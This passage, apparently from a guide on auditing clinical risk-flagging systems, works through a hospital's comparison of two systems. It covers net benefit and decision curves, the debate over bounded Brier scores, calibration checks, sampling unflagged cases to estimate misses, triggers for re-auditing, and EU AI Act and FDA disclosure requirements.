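At threshold t, the penalty for a false alarm is t/(1 − t) when a caught case is worth 1. At a cost ratio of 10:1 the penalty is one tenth, so ten false alarms cancel out one catch. Net benefit is Peirce's 1884 formula for the profit per forecast, with the profit on a correct warning set to 1. At any one threshold, it ranks systems in the same order as expected cost.

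A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold. Multiplied by 10,000 to give the yearly figure for the hospital, the values are:

| Threshold | Cost ratio | System A | System B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 99:1 | 85 | 59.5 | 0 |
| 2.0% | 50:1 | 75 | 59 | −98 |
| 3.6% | 27:1 | 58 | 58 | −267 |
| 4.8% | 20:1 | 45.5 | 57.5 | −395 |
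| 9.1% | 10:1 | −4 | 55 | −890 |

On a graph with the threshold along the bottom, the line for flagging nothing stays at zero. The line for flagging everything starts at 100, where false alarms carry almost no weight, then drops steeply and crosses zero at 1%, the prevalence. System A's line starts at 95 and falls more slowly, crossing System B's line at 3.6% and reaching zero at 8.8%. System B's line starts at 60, is almost flat across the hospital's range, and doesn't reach zero until 54.5%. Each line reaches zero where the threshold equals the precision of the flags, because beyond that point the false alarms outweigh the correct flags.

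Only the range from 2.0% to 9.1% matters to this hospital. System A is higher in the left part of that range, and System B is higher in the rest.

These lines keep each system's flags fixed, since the hospital has only one operating point for each. With the underlying probabilities, it could draw a standard decision curve, which applies a new threshold at every point. System A might then do much better at 10:1 by flagging fewer people, and could even be the better system at every ratio. The hospital should ask for the probabilities as well as the counts.

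### The dispute over averaging

Curves can be awkward for comparing dozens of models, whereas the Brier score gives a single number by averaging over all thresholds. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017), Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected that this average includes cost ratios no clinician would consider plausible. They preferred to compare net benefit at thresholds doctors might use, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. Their objection applies to the hospital, because only 7% of the Brier score's weight falls within its threshold range of 2.0% to 9.1%.

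Flores and colleagues accept the objection but not the conclusion. They keep the average and restrict it to a plausible range from a to b. To calculate their bounded Brier score, one first moves every predicted probability below a up to a, and every one above b down to b. This is called clipping. With y for the outcome (1 or 0) and s for the predicted probability, the score is

[average of (y − clipped s)² − average of (y − clipped y)²] / (b − a)

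For the hospital, clipping would raise predictions of 0.1% and 1% to 2%, because nobody with a threshold in the range would flag either patient. The second average removes the penalty that clipping would impose even on perfect predictions.

They tried the method on breast-cancer prevention, where doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk. Experts disagree about how high the risk should be, and the usual suggestions run from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to cost ratios from about 59:1 to 32:1. The researchers compared three ordinary models with one trained around a 2% threshold:

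| | Three ordinary models | Model trained around 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all thresholds | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

Lower scores are better, so the last model is the worst by the ordinary score but the best in the range doctors would use. That range gets about 1.3% of the weight in the ordinary score. Moderate changes to the limits did not change the ranking.

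The two sides agree on the main point, that a score should ignore implausible costs. Flores and colleagues also repeated the 2017 comparison and found that their bounded score ranked tests much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did, except where net benefit varied a lot between thresholds. They still object to averaging net benefit, because net benefit gives every true positive the same value at every threshold. Men who agree about the value of surviving prostate cancer may disagree about living with the side effects of treatment, so the value of catching their cancers can differ too.

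Restricting the range still leaves a judgement about how to average within it. The bounded Brier score weights thresholds evenly. For the hospital, that puts half the weight on ratios below about 17:1 and makes System B's average cost about a third lower than System A's. Weighting ratios from 10:1 to 50:1 evenly instead, with the cost of a false alarm held constant, makes System A's average cost about 9% lower than System B's. When two curves cross inside the plausible range, as these do, the decision curve is more useful than either average. The bounded score is more useful for narrowing down a long list of models, provided they output calibrated probabilities.

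### Probabilities behind the false alarms

Costs and curves show whether a system flags too many cases for a given cost ratio, but not whether it overstates the probability of a complication. The false alarms alone can't show this either, because none of those patients had the complication, whatever probability the system gave them. The hospital has to compare the probabilities given to the false alarms with how often the complication occurred among all patients given similar probabilities.

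Of the 975 patients whom only System A flags, 35 (3.6%) are true cases and 940 are false alarms. If System A gave them all a probability of about 4%, it is well calibrated for this group, and someone with a ratio of 10:1 can stop the over-inclusion by raising the threshold to 9.1%.

Now suppose it gave them 60%. Raising the threshold to 9.1% would remove no flags, and a doctor who reads "60%" may start treatment without waiting for the nurse. The hospital would then have to recalibrate the scores on patients whose outcomes it knows.

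When a product shows only a label such as "high risk", the hospital can print the measured precision next to it, so staff know that about 9 in 100 of System A's flags are correct.

The same probabilities help with the sixth step. If a conventional classifier is calibrated, its threshold gives its cost ratio directly. For a language model, the hospital can ask for probabilities and decisions separately and infer the ratio from them, as the section on telling a model the costs explains. Yamin and colleagues compare a model's decisions with its own probabilities, so the hospital can use several hundred old records without asking doctors to label them. It does need labelled records to infer the ratio from the true risks instead.

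The hospital should then state ratios of 10:1, 27:1 and 50:1 in the prompt, in at least two wordings, using the model version and reasoning setting it plans to buy. The model should flag more patients with each increase in the ratio, and the inferred ratio should be close to the stated one under both wordings. If this doesn't happen, the hospital can use only the model's probability and apply the threshold with ordinary software.

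### Checking the cases nobody flagged

Suppliers' recall figures come from their own test data, and a deployer sees few of its own misses unless it looks for them. Zabaleta and Lin checked a random sample of 500 of the 36,816 records that their voting rule had discarded and found two misses.

That suggests about 147 misses in total, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.05% to 1.44%. A sample of 500 would contain two or more misses only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower end, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. The total missed could range from about 18 to 530. The researchers had confirmed 1,819 relevant records, so their recall was probably between 77% and 99%.

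Even if the sample of 500 records had contained no misses, recall could still have been as low as 89%. When a sample of n cases contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 500 records that is 0.6%, or about 220 missed records.

Good systems are especially hard to check this way. System A leaves 8,915 patients unflagged, and only five of them have the complication. A random sample of 500 has a 75% chance of containing none of the five. If the hospital found none, it still couldn't rule out about 50 misses, which would mean a recall of around 65%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the hospital would have to check more than 2,000 unflagged patients without finding a miss.

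Sampling more heavily where misses are likely can help an audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of the content its users see breaks its rules. Content with more views and higher risk scores is more likely to enter the daily sample. Each sampled item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. Content with a low score must still have some chance of selection, or the estimate would leave it out.

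If the hospital is testing both systems, it can use System A to look for System B's misses. The 975 patients whom only System A flags include 35 of System B's 40 misses. Checking 250 of these patients would find about nine misses, and since each patient checked represents 3.9 patients, the estimate is 35. A simple random sample of 500 would find about two of the 40.

The hospital should also check 250 of the 8,915 patients whom neither system flags. It will probably find no misses, but there could still be up to about 105 among the 8,915. If it does find one, that patient represents about 36 and roughly doubles the estimate. Targeted sampling is therefore much better at exposing a weakness that another system can detect than at ruling out one that both systems share.

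The people checking the sample make mistakes too. If a labeller recognises a share r of true cases and wrongly labels a share f of harmless ones as true, the measured prevalence is

r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Dobi and colleagues point out that when one case in 1,000 is true, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the measured cases false. The same problem could affect Zabaleta and Lin's sample. If a reader wrongly accepted one irrelevant record in 500, that error would account for one of the two misses. A second reader should therefore recheck every apparent miss, which takes little work because there are so few.

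User complaints are a poor substitute for sampling. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of harmful content correlated only weakly with user reports the company had confirmed.

### When to repeat the audit

The hospital can work out in advance which changes would reverse its choice. Suppose it settles on a ratio of 20:1 and buys System B. If both systems keep the same recall and false-positive rate, the break-even ratio falls as the complication becomes more common, reaching 20:1 at a prevalence of about 1.3%. Above that prevalence, System A is the better choice. Lombardo and colleagues make this kind of adjustment by reweighting the test cases to match the local mix, so the hospital doesn't need a new test set unless the patients themselves have changed.

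A trigger is useful only if the hospital can detect it. A rise from 1% to 1.3% means about 134 cases a year instead of 100, which is clear enough, but only about 11 cases a month instead of 8, which could easily be chance. Pinterest's system alerts an employee only when a weekly change is larger than the smallest one its samples can reliably detect. Staff then have the same items relabelled before they accept that the change is real.

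The next audit should also happen sooner if the way people handle flags changes. If the hospital cuts the nurses' hours, or nurses start to dismiss flags without reading them, the second check that justified the ratio is weaker. A new model version, prompt or reasoning setting calls for repeating at least the fifth and sixth steps.

The hospital may need to ask its supplier to announce such changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, US law lets a medical device maker agree on certain changes with the regulator in advance and then make them without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective.

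### What the law requires suppliers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to declare a metric but not a cost ratio. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission's *Article 13* page lists the same information among the required contents of the instructions. Article 15 doesn't name a metric or require separate figures for misses and false alarms, so under that article System A's supplier could declare a balanced accuracy of 0.93 without mentioning that nine in ten flags are wrong.

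These rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

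It is also unclear how much accuracy is "appropriate". *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, treats this as one of the open questions about implementing the Act, and attributes much of the difficulty to the variety of systems and uses the Act covers. A technical standard on accuracy could make the requirement more specific, but it was still in development when Spain's AI agency, AESIA, wrote its *Robustness guideline*.

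The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has issued draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It has an appendix on validating performance and an example of a model card, which summarises a system's purpose and performance. The guidance is nonbinding, and the FDA has put the final version on the second of its two priority lists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after they go on sale.

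A deployer can require the four counts, the prevalence in the test data and the stated probabilities before buying, without waiting for any of this. The same items are worth looking for in a published study of a clinical prediction model, whatever reporting checklist its authors followed.

### What an audit cannot settle

The audit can show that the nurse manager and the patients' representatives would choose different systems, but it can't determine whose ratio should be used. That depends on who bears the consequences of the errors and who is accountable for them.

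Its figures are also averages. Suppose ten of the 100 patients with the complication are children, and System A catches eight of them. With so few cases, its true recall for children could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The hospital could buy a system that works well for adults and badly for children, and the table of costs would not show it. Expected cost also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, so it leaves out how too many alerts gradually wear down the nurses' attention.

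The calculations also do not show that patients do better where hospitals carry out such audits. The breast-cancer example changed which model scored best on existing records, and the sample of discarded papers measured the misses in a single review. Neither compared organisations that audited their systems with ones that did not. A group of hospitals could test this by randomly choosing which of them audit before buying, then comparing deaths, delayed treatments and hours of staff time.
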